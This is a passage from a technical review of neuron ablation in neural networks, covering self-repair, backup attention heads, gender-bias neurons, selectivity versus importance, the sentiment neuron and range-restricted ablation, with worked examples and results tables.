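In this invented example, a neuron responds to both French text and colour codes, the strings such as "#FF8800" that specify colours on web pages. The effects are in nats, the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm.

| Text | Share of corpus | Effect where present | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2% | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Colour codes | 1% | 0.30 | 0.003 |
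| Everything else | 97% | 0 | 0 |

Colour codes account for 0.003 of the neuron's total effect of 0.005 nats, or 60%. But a researcher who compares only French with English prose will find an effect of 0.10 nats on the French and none on the English, so the neuron will look perfectly specific to French.

Replacing the English prose with the whole rest of the corpus would not help much. The average effect on text that isn't French is 0.003 divided by 0.98, or about 0.0031 nats. The effect on French is about 33 times as large, which most people would accept as strong evidence of specificity, even though the ablation does three times as much damage to a colour code as to French. It would be better to rank individual texts by how much the ablation harms them, which would put the colour codes at the top.

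The 60% also depends on the corpus. In a collection of web code with 5% colour codes and 0.1% French, colour codes would account for more than 99% of the same neuron's total effect. So we can't say what the neuron mostly does without specifying the corpus. If French and colour codes often appeared together, the formula would also need another term, because the effect of losing both may differ from the sum of the separate effects.

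This problem arises in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which ablates neurons selective for one semantic role, such as the agent who performs an action or the location where it happens. In its test data, 55.8% of the items are themes (the thing acted on), 20.8% are agents and only 5.6% are locations. The paper warns that the overall score is therefore a weighted average that may not match the effect on any one role. An ablation that completely destroyed the model's handling of locations might barely change the overall score. In one model, ablating the agent neurons raised the overall score from 5.4% to 11.2%, but this may be noise because it comes from a single training run and a very low baseline.

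Mean ablation complicates the invented example further. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on French, 6 on colour codes and 0 elsewhere. Its mean over the corpus is

$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 6 = 0.10$$

Mean ablation sets the neuron to 0.10, which removes nearly all of the French and colour-code signals, so on those texts it is close to zero ablation. But it also adds a weak signal to the 97% of the corpus where the neuron was silent. How much this matters depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. If the two are proportional, 0.10 units of unwanted activation raise the loss by 0.005 nats, and about half of the measured average effect comes from text that contains neither feature. If harm grows with the square of the error, that share is at most about 5%. Quadratic growth seems more plausible for a trained model, since training should have removed most of the benefit or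 harm from small constant shifts.

The problem is worse if the researcher takes the mean over the test set. In a set that is half French and half English, the mean is 1. French passages lose half their usual signal, and English passages gain a signal half as strong as the usual French one. If the harm is proportional to the change in activation, the loss rises by 0.05 nats in both languages, and the neuron no longer looks specific to French.

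Now suppose the model spreads French evenly over ten neurons, and removing all ten raises the loss on French text by 0.10 nats. If their effects are additive, each single ablation raises the loss by 0.01 nats, which is easy to miss. If one of the ten also responds to colour codes as before, colour codes now make up about 94% of its total effect. If the increase in loss instead grows with the square of the signal removed, removing a tenth of the signal raises the loss by only 0.001 nats. The ten single effects then add up to 0.01 nats, a tenth of the effect of removing all ten together. In either case, a researcher ablating the neurons one at a time could easily conclude that none of them has anything to do with French.

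### When ablation does nothing

The inference from "no effect" to "no role" therefore fails when neurons are redundant. It can also fail when later layers make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and so rewards a network for coping with their absence.

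The clearest example involves attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. When GPT-2 small reads a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone and Mary is the only other person mentioned, three heads help it predict "Mary". The logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57. Ablating all three heads reduces that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*). Ablating these eight heads along with the three main ones does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

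A single ablation underestimates the importance of both the main heads and their backups, because the backups take over when a main head is removed and do little otherwise. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup is sometimes impossible to detect in the intact model. They construct a case where a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one has no effect. The two differ only after the main part is removed.

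Their solution is to ablate each candidate with the main heads in place and again without them, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The method only works if the researcher already knows the main heads, so it cannot help someone who has ablated one neuron and seen no effect.

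Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without going through any later component. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

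Some of this compensation comes from a part of the model that does nothing but rescale. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. If $D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and no later component responds, the change in the logit is

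$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, ablation removes the head's contribution of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Ablating one MLP neuron normally changes the stream's length much less than ablating a head, so rescaling probably matters less for single-neuron ablations.

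Another mechanism does involve individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons in the final MLP layer that behave this way, and the neurons involved differ between prompts.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of opposition is the whole explanation, and that the word "repair" is misleading. On this account, some later components always push against the ablated one, and the ablation only removes what they were pushing against, without anything in the model reacting to the damage.

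Their evidence is unusually relevant here because it concerns single MLP neurons. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving one neuron the activation it had on the partner statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right answer. In the other three models, doing the same to a pair of neurons removed between 53.9% and 56.6%.

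They then changed these main neurons by different amounts and measured what 81 later units contributed to the answer. For 68 of the units, the contribution changed in proportion to the size of the intervention, at least within the normal range of activations. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the main neurons. This proportional change supports their account, because the contribution of a backup that switches on when the main signal disappears should stay flat up to some threshold and then rise, whereas that of a constant counterweight should weaken steadily as the signal does.

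This is good evidence about true-or-false questions, but it is less clear how far it extends. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose the 81 units because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. Rushing and Nanda, working with general text, thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism. The two studies also disagree about rescaling, which explains at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The results may differ because replacing an activation with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, while deleting a head usually does.

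Ahmad and colleagues also show that zero and mean ablation intervene by a different amount on each prompt. They measure the amount as a dose. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two partner statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If $m$ is the midpoint, $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original one, and $v$ is the inserted value, the dose is

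$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner (the numbers are invented). Zeroing the neuron on the true statement is a dose of −2, so the model gets a stronger "false" signal than the false statement itself would produce. Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct answer. The neuron distinguishes true statements from false ones, but because ablating it harms performance on true statements and improves it on false ones, a researcher could easily conclude that it matters only for true statements.

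Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the mean is 2, this pair gets a dose of 0, but a pair with activations of 2.2 and 2.0 gets a dose of −1, the same as a complete swap. Pairs that the neuron barely distinguishes can therefore get the largest doses.

Researchers can at least look for backups before they conclude anything. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what was left. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing. This makes a compact backup unlikely, but the study acknowledges that a backup spread thinly over many connections could have escaped the search.

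### Gender neurons

A study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues shows how these problems combine. They extended the "nurse" experiment, in which they replaced the activations of hidden-state neurons with their values for "man", to 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. For professions stereotyped as male, they used "woman" instead. In GPT-2 small, intervening on about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as intervening on all of them. This result does not by itself justify calling these the model's gender-bias neurons.

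However, the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the individual effects. In GPT-2 small, the single-neuron effects summed to 4.0, while intervening on every neuron at once had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 large, the figures were 2.1 and 96.9. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another's effects.

Part of this gap comes from the measure, which is the proportional change in a ratio. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4% independently, their single effects add up to 4.0, but together they multiply the ratio by $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, an effect of about 49. So compounding could account for a good part of the gap in GPT-2 small without any special interaction between neurons. It explains much less in GPT-2 large, where the single effects add up to 2.1 and compounding them gives an effect of only about 7.

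A more serious problem for the label "gender bias" is that the inserted activations come from "man", a word that is male by definition. The neurons that matter most may therefore be those that carry the ordinary meaning of "man". More than half of the selected neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer after them, where activations encode little beyond the identity of the input word. Giving those neurons their "man" values may be much like editing the prompt. The experiment shows that information about gender passes through these neurons, but it cannot show whether the effect comes from a stereotype about nurses or from the fact that "man" takes the pronoun "he".

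*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to make that separation. Some of its prompts test for stereotypes. For example, a biased model completes "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she". Other prompts, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", test knowledge of a word's meaning. If a set of neurons encodes only bias, ablating it should change the model's completions for the first kind of prompt but not the second.

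They selected MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B using only stereotyped prompts. The selection method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up how much each step changes the probability of the expected answer. They then ablated the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons together. The table gives the average probability of the expected answer, as a percentage of the total for three candidates: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they".

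| Ablation of 50 neurons | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, top neurons, set to zero | 67.7 → 47.0 | 91.5 → 79.9 |
| Llama, top neurons, set to mean | 67.7 → 61.5 | 91.5 → 88.2 |
| Olmo, top neurons, set to mean | 63.7 → 49.8 | 90.1 → 57.5 |
| Llama, random neurons, set to zero | 67.7 → 67.7 | 91.5 → 91.5 |
| Llama, stereotype-only neurons, set to zero | 67.7 → 68.0 | 91.5 → 91.8 |

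Ablating the random neurons changed almost nothing, so the harm from ablating the selected neurons is not just the effect of losing any 50 neurons. But ablating the selected neurons also harmed factual knowledge. Zeroing the top neurons in Llama lowered scores by 20.6 points on the stereotyped prompts and 11.6 on the factual ones. In Olmo, mean ablation lowered scores by 32.5 points on factual knowledge, more than twice the 13.9-point drop on the stereotypes it was supposed to remove.

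In Llama, the ablation reduced the share of stereotyped prompts on which the model preferred the stereotyped answer from 78.75% to 52.5%. Someone who tested only those prompts would have reported a success. But the share on which the model preferred the opposite gender also fell, from 21.25% to 17.5%, and the neutral word made up the difference. The ablation seems to have weakened gendered answers in general.

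Some evidence also suggests broader disruption. Veloso and Schütze counted the parts of speech among Olmo's ten most likely next tokens on stereotyped pronoun prompts. After they ablated five neurons, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130 and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. Losing a stereotype about nurses should move probability from "she" to other personal pronouns, such as "he" or "they", rather than make the model predict a verb after "isn't".

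The last row of the table comes from an attempt to find neurons for stereotypes alone. Veloso and Schütze kept only neurons that scored highly for the stereotyped prompts and not for any other type. Ablating 50 of these did no harm, which suggests that the neurons that mattered for stereotypes were mostly also used for factual gender. But excluding the shared neurons may have left only weak ones, or other neurons may have compensated, so the result doesn't prove that the models have no separate representation of stereotypes.

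Veloso and Schütze conclude that ablation is an unreliable way to remove bias, and their numbers support this. But their study is not evidence of polysemanticity, because stereotyped and factual gender are closely related, and a neuron that responds to both may represent gender. The word "bias" made the label too narrow, but the neuron could still have one meaning. Ablating 50 neurons together also doesn't show that any single one serves both purposes.

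### The Donkey Kong transistor

A label can also come from the wrong vocabulary. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers and game consoles. In a simulation of the chip, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) still started.

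Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others when removed, and in some cases only one game stopped. By the logic of a lesion study, a transistor that is necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games counts as a Donkey Kong transistor.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it depends on the operation that the missing transistor supports. Jonas and Kording expect the result not to carry over to other games.

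This example is harder to dismiss than the French neuron that also responds to colour codes. The Donkey Kong transistor passes the study's only test for off-target effects, since the other two games still start without it. Testing more games would probably expose the error, but it would not identify the transistor as part of an adder, because the tests only distinguish between games. Researchers who test a neuron against a list of languages or topics face the same problem if its real function is an intermediate computational step with no everyday name.

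The lack of an effect from removing the other 1,565 transistors also doesn't show that they were unimportant, because Jonas and Kording simulated only the start-up of each game. A transistor could be essential to a later stage and still appear useless. Recording activity was no more reliable than removing parts. They found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they examined was directly related to brightness.

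The analogy is limited because engineers designed the chip, and removing one transistor often stops it entirely, whereas removing one neuron from a language model usually increases its loss only slightly. But these differences mostly affect the size of an ablation effect, and the difficulty with the Donkey Kong transistor is how to describe what it does. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for example by making the processor repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a set of prompts that differ only in the one thing under study.

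## Whether a neuron's selectivity predicts what its removal breaks

Researchers usually choose which neuron to ablate by its selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to one class of input than to others. A neuron's importance is measured separately, by the effect of removing it (the ablation effect). For example, a neuron is selective for French if it is much more active on French than on other text, and important for French if the model handles French worse without it. Measuring selectivity requires only recorded activations, while measuring importance requires ablating the neuron, so it would be convenient if selectivity predicted importance.

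Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all the other classes:

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron whose activation averages 3 on French and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The score is 0 if the average is the same for every class, and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class.

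This formula doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the model. Halving all of a neuron's activations leaves $S$ unchanged but halves what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A high score also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that is equally active on two of 1,000 classes and inactive on the rest scores 0.998. The index also requires non-negative activations, so it needs adapting for gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. A gated neuron that averages 1 on French and −0.5 elsewhere would score 3, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

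Morcos and colleagues point out a different weakness: a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about the class, and found similar results.

### Overall damage and damage to one class

Morcos and colleagues studied three image classifiers. The smallest recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the next sorted small photographs into ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and the largest, a 50-layer network, was trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The two larger classifiers were convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same detector at every position in the image and produces a map of activations. Ablating such a unit means setting its whole map to zero.

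They chose zero because replacing units with their means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. Pochinkov and colleagues found that zeroing did slightly more damage in Mistral 7B. Zero may do less damage in these image networks because their nonlinearity turns every negative input into zero, so the later layers routinely receive that value.

They then ablated units one at a time and compared the increase in loss on test images with each unit's selectivity. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to increase the loss less. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective units did no more harm than ablating unselective ones.

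Pooling units from all layers should produce some negative correlation, because selectivity rises with depth in the two larger networks while the damage from ablation falls. But Morcos and colleagues also analysed the layers separately, and found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers and that the later layers showed none.

They also suggested that selective units might harm a network. Part of their evidence was that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made units less selective and the network more robust to losing them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested this by adding a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity. Networks trained to be less selective lost little accuracy, while those trained to be more selective performed worse. In one network, test accuracy differed by up to 6% between penalising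 and rewarding selectivity.

This shows that a network can do well without very selective units, but not what happens when a researcher removes a selective unit from a network that has learned to use it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, answered this question by measuring the accuracy lost on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

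These losses barely change overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes with equal numbers of images. The drops for youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which lowers the average by about 0.1 points. The 50-point loss on waterfalls lowers it by 0.14 points. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by one point on every class, overall accuracy would fall by a full point, and the unit would look seven times as important.

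The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed in their own network that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the class that suffered most. Selectivity predicted how concentrated the damage would be, and concentrated damage barely changes average accuracy. Ait Hou and Hwa's ablations of sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 give some evidence of the same pattern in a language model.

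A "worst class" chosen from 365 is a little suspect, since the largest of many noisy measurements will be large by chance. Zhou and colleagues used a good control for this. They rotated the layer's activations at random, zeroed one coordinate, and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single unit. Removing a single unit damaged its worst class more than removing a random direction did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

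Selectivity was less successful at predicting which class a unit's removal would harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the places network from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple classifier on three copies to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for every class, then tested it on the other two. The classifier was wrong about most units, but its 38% accuracy was far better than guessing among 365 classes.

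The bed unit suggests one reason. Beds are a feature of several classes, and removing the unit impaired classification of youth hostels most. Someone who named units after their largest ablation effect would have called it the youth hostel unit. This is a further reason for caution about Morcos and colleagues' result. They acknowledge that they measured selectivity only for classes and that selectivity for features might behave differently.

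Training also affects how much a single unit matters to a class. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout on half the units in one layer, ablating any one unit in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. The information about each class had spread across the layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that, within one network, some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

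### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI described the best-known selective neuron in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that updates a running state as it reads text in order, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. The state had 4,096 entries, called units, which differ from the MLP neurons of a transformer. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

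To test the unit, Radford and colleagues ran the network on IMDB film reviews and recorded its final value for each. They classified each review by whether that value exceeded a threshold, and were right 92.30% of the time. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units scored 92.88%. The researchers took this small difference to suggest that the single unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

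Fixing the unit's value at 1 while the model was writing reviews produced positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced negative ones, though these sometimes contained positive sentences. This is good evidence that the unit influences the text, though it doesn't show that it is the only unit that does. The intervention also tests for misrepresentation, which an ablation does not.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained classifiers on the network's final state with all the units, with the sentiment neuron removed, and with the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on four collections of reviews.

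| Units available | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly, probably by chance. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 units picked at random. Most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The other units held much of the same information, so it was a mistake to infer that one unit held nearly all the information because it did nearly as well as all of them.

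This experiment differs from the ablations described so far in two ways that make the neuron look less necessary. First, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so the classifier could learn to use whatever substitutes existed, which a model with fixed weights can't do. Second, they deleted the unit only after the network had processed the whole review. In a recurrent network, each unit's value at one step can affect all the others at the next, so some of the other units may have carried information about sentiment because the sentiment neuron had influenced them earlier. The experiment shows that information about sentiment was available in other units at the end of a review, but not how well the network would have written reviews with the unit switched off throughout.

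The label "sentiment" may also overstate what the neuron tracks. When Donnelly and Roegiest added one positive word to the end of each Stanford review, the accuracy of the classifier that used the whole final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. One extra word barely reduced accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30%. The final state seems to weight the sentiment of the most recent words heavily. This test used all the units together, so it is weaker evidence about the sentiment neuron alone, although Radford and colleagues also described that unit as tracking local sentiment.

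Researchers studying transformers later looked for sentiment in directions that combine many units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, across a range of models, one direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment, and that intervening on this direction changes the models' behaviour.

### How much the strongest activations matter

Selectivity measures and labels based on top examples give most weight to the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, asked how much of a neuron's effect comes from those inputs. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

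They zeroed one unit at a time and recorded its impact on each image. Let $c$ be 1 if the intact network classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $L$ be its loss on the image. Let $c'$ and $L'$ be the same quantities after ablation. The impact on image $x$ is

$$I(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c(x) - c'(x)}{\sum c} + \frac{L'(x) - L(x)}{\sum L}\right)$$

where the sums run over all the images. This averages the unit's effects on accuracy and on loss, each as a share of the network's total, and it is positive when the unit was helping. They then sorted the images by how strongly they activated the unit and calculated what share of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$, ignoring signs:

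$$\text{TI}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |I(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The table gives averages over all units and over those in the final group of layers, where strong activations mattered most.

| Images, from the most activating down | Share of impact, all units | Share of impact, final layers |
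|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Strongly activating images matter more than average ones. The top 100 each account for seven to eight times their proportional share of what the unit does. But there are so few of them that together they account for only 1.5%, so a researcher who studies only those images misses the rest.

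The measure probably exaggerates how widely a unit's usefulness is spread across images. It ignores the sign of each change in loss, so small increases on some images and small decreases on others add up instead of cancelling. Thousands of tiny fluctuations on weakly activating images can therefore make up a large share of the total. The result also may not carry over to language models, where zero-ablating a neuron that is close to zero on most tokens changes little on those tokens. The dispute of late 2026, discussed later, also concerns how much strong activations matter in language models.

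Unit 136 responded to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations, and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Methods that used only the highest activations identified snow and missed the dogs. The two may be partly related, since huskies and sleds often appear in the same photograph, but "snow" would be a poor guide to what ablating the unit would break.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts fitted to its whole range of activations. To test a description, they used it to predict the unit's activations on new images, then replaced the real values in the network with the predictions. A score of 1 means the network's loss on each image stayed the same, and 0 means the description did no better than inserting the unit's average activation everywhere. The best earlier method scored 0.02 and theirs scored 0.07. Their predictions had a correlation of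 about 0.38 with the real activations, so a description that tracks a unit's activity moderately well can still capture almost none of its effect on the network.

### Ablating only part of a neuron's range

If a neuron responds to different concepts at different strengths, a researcher might remove one concept by ablating the neuron only when its activation is in the matching range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, developed a method for this. Their neurons are entries in a layer's hidden state, so they belong to the residual stream and not to the MLP. To remove the concept "sports" from a model that sorts news stories by topic, the method works as follows:

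1. Run the model on labelled stories and record every neuron's activation at the token where the model gives its answer (or, for BERT, at a special summary token).
2. Rank the neurons by their average absolute activation on sports stories, and keep the top 30% or 50%.
3. For each of these neurons, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activations on sports stories.
4. On a new story, set a neuron to zero if its activation is between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$, and leave it alone otherwise.

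Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activations on one concept roughly follow a bell curve, so the range should contain about 98.8% of them. Zeroing the neuron only within this range protects other concepts better when the bell curves are farther apart. Suppose a neuron's activations on business stories have the same standard deviation as those on sports stories but a different mean. The table gives the share of business stories on which the sports ablation would still zero the neuron.

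| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Business stories affected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 93% |

The two means have to be very far apart for the ranges to separate cleanly. Most people would call a neuron selective if its means were two standard deviations apart, but at that distance the method affects more than two thirds of the stories it is meant to leave alone.

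Haider and colleagues compared their method with zeroing the same neurons on every input. They used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for each task, and Llama-3.2-3B with a few worked examples in the prompt. The tasks were to classify news stories by topic (4 classes), messages by emotion (6) and encyclopedia entries by category (14). The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the target class and on the other classes.

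| Model and task | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Others, whole neurons | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

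In all six cases, restricting the ablation to a range did almost as much damage to the target class as ablating whole neurons, and less to the other classes. The remaining off-target damage was small in GPT-2, but in Llama it was still so large that removing one emotion would have destroyed most of the model's ability to recognise the others. Accuracy also makes the GPT-2 news result look slightly better than it was, since the model's average confidence in the right answer for the other topics fell by 22.3 points with the range method and by 16.3 points with whole neurons.

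In a third model, a fine-tuned BERT, the choice of method hardly affected accuracy because ablating half the neurons outright did not reduce accuracy on the other classes.

Overlap between concepts explains much of the variation. Haider and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activations overlapped for every pair of concepts. In Llama, the overlap was below 25% in only 4% of cases for emotions, 18% for news topics and 27% for encyclopedia categories. The range method saved about 10, 18 and 25 points of accuracy on the other classes, respectively. The ordering was the same in GPT-2. For emotions in Llama, 42% of cases had an overlap above 75%, which means the two concepts' ranges were nearly identical. Early layers also separate concepts poorly. In GPT-2, distinct curves for different topics began to appear only around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers.

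The width of the range has a modest effect. Haider and colleagues varied it for GPT-2 on news stories and found that the damage to the target stopped growing at about 2.4 standard deviations. Accuracy on the other topics stayed above 93% up to 2.7 standard deviations, then fell to 88% at 4.5.

The range method did much less harm to Llama's general abilities than ablating whole neurons. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.0 on Wikipedia text. Ablating whole neurons raised this to between 11.6 and 12.8, while the range method raised it only to about 8, partly because it zeroes fewer activations. A useful control would be to place ranges of the same width at random, adjusted to include as many activations on ordinary text. If those did equally little harm, the low perplexity would not be evidence of where concepts are.

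A gentler version reduces activations without always removing them. If an activation $x$ lies within the range, Haider and colleagues multiply it by

$$a(x) = 0.5 \cdot \frac{|x - \mu|}{2.5\sigma}$$

An activation at the concept's mean becomes zero, and one at the edge of the range keeps half its value. This worked better than treating the whole range alike. For one encyclopedia category in Llama, it lowered accuracy on the other categories by 21.5 points, compared with 55.1 for replacing activations within the range with a fixed average and 68.5 for replacing all of the neurons' activations this way.

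An MLP neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron whose activation is 4 on sports stories and 1 on business stories adds four times as much of the same vector on sports stories. The two ranges can represent different concepts in the model only if some later computation responds nonlinearly to the amount. The same is true of an entry in the hidden state. The range method shows that the size of an activation helps predict which concept is present, which makes it a useful guide for an intervention. This could be true even if the model did not distinguish between the ranges, so the method does not establish that a polysemantic neuron is several monosemantic ranges.

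The experiments also provide weaker evidence of polysemanticity than they seem to. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active for more than one class, but a neuron that is highly active on all text would qualify without representing any of the classes. They also ablated 30% or 50% of the hidden state at once, so the results describe large groups of neurons and don't show an activation range in any single neuron.

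### Full and partial suppression compared

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of ranges. It compared several ways of suppressing a concept, both in the hidden state of a language model and in the units of sparse autoencoders trained on it. These included the range method and a method introduced in the paper, which uses the distributions of all the concepts instead of only the target's.

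For an activation $x$, let $f_m(x)$ be how common that value is on concept $m$. Assuming that all the concepts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the activation came from target concept $i$ is

$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}$$

The method multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi_i(x)$ if the activation lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If a value is three times as common on sports stories as on all the other topics combined, $\pi$ is 0.75 and a quarter of the activation remains. If four topics overlap completely, $\pi$ is 0.25 and three quarters remains. The range method would have set the activation to zero in both cases.

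The table gives the results for the hidden state of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. In each cell, the first number is the loss of accuracy on the target concept and the second is the average loss on the other concepts, both in percentage points.

| Task | Whole neurons | Range only | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 28.4 / 18.7 | 27.6 / 19.4 | 35.6 / 0.8 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 36.4 / 19.4 | 35.7 / 18.9 | 12.6 / 1.3 |
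| Emotions | 12.6 / 8.7 | 12.5 / 8.9 | 6.6 / 1.5 |
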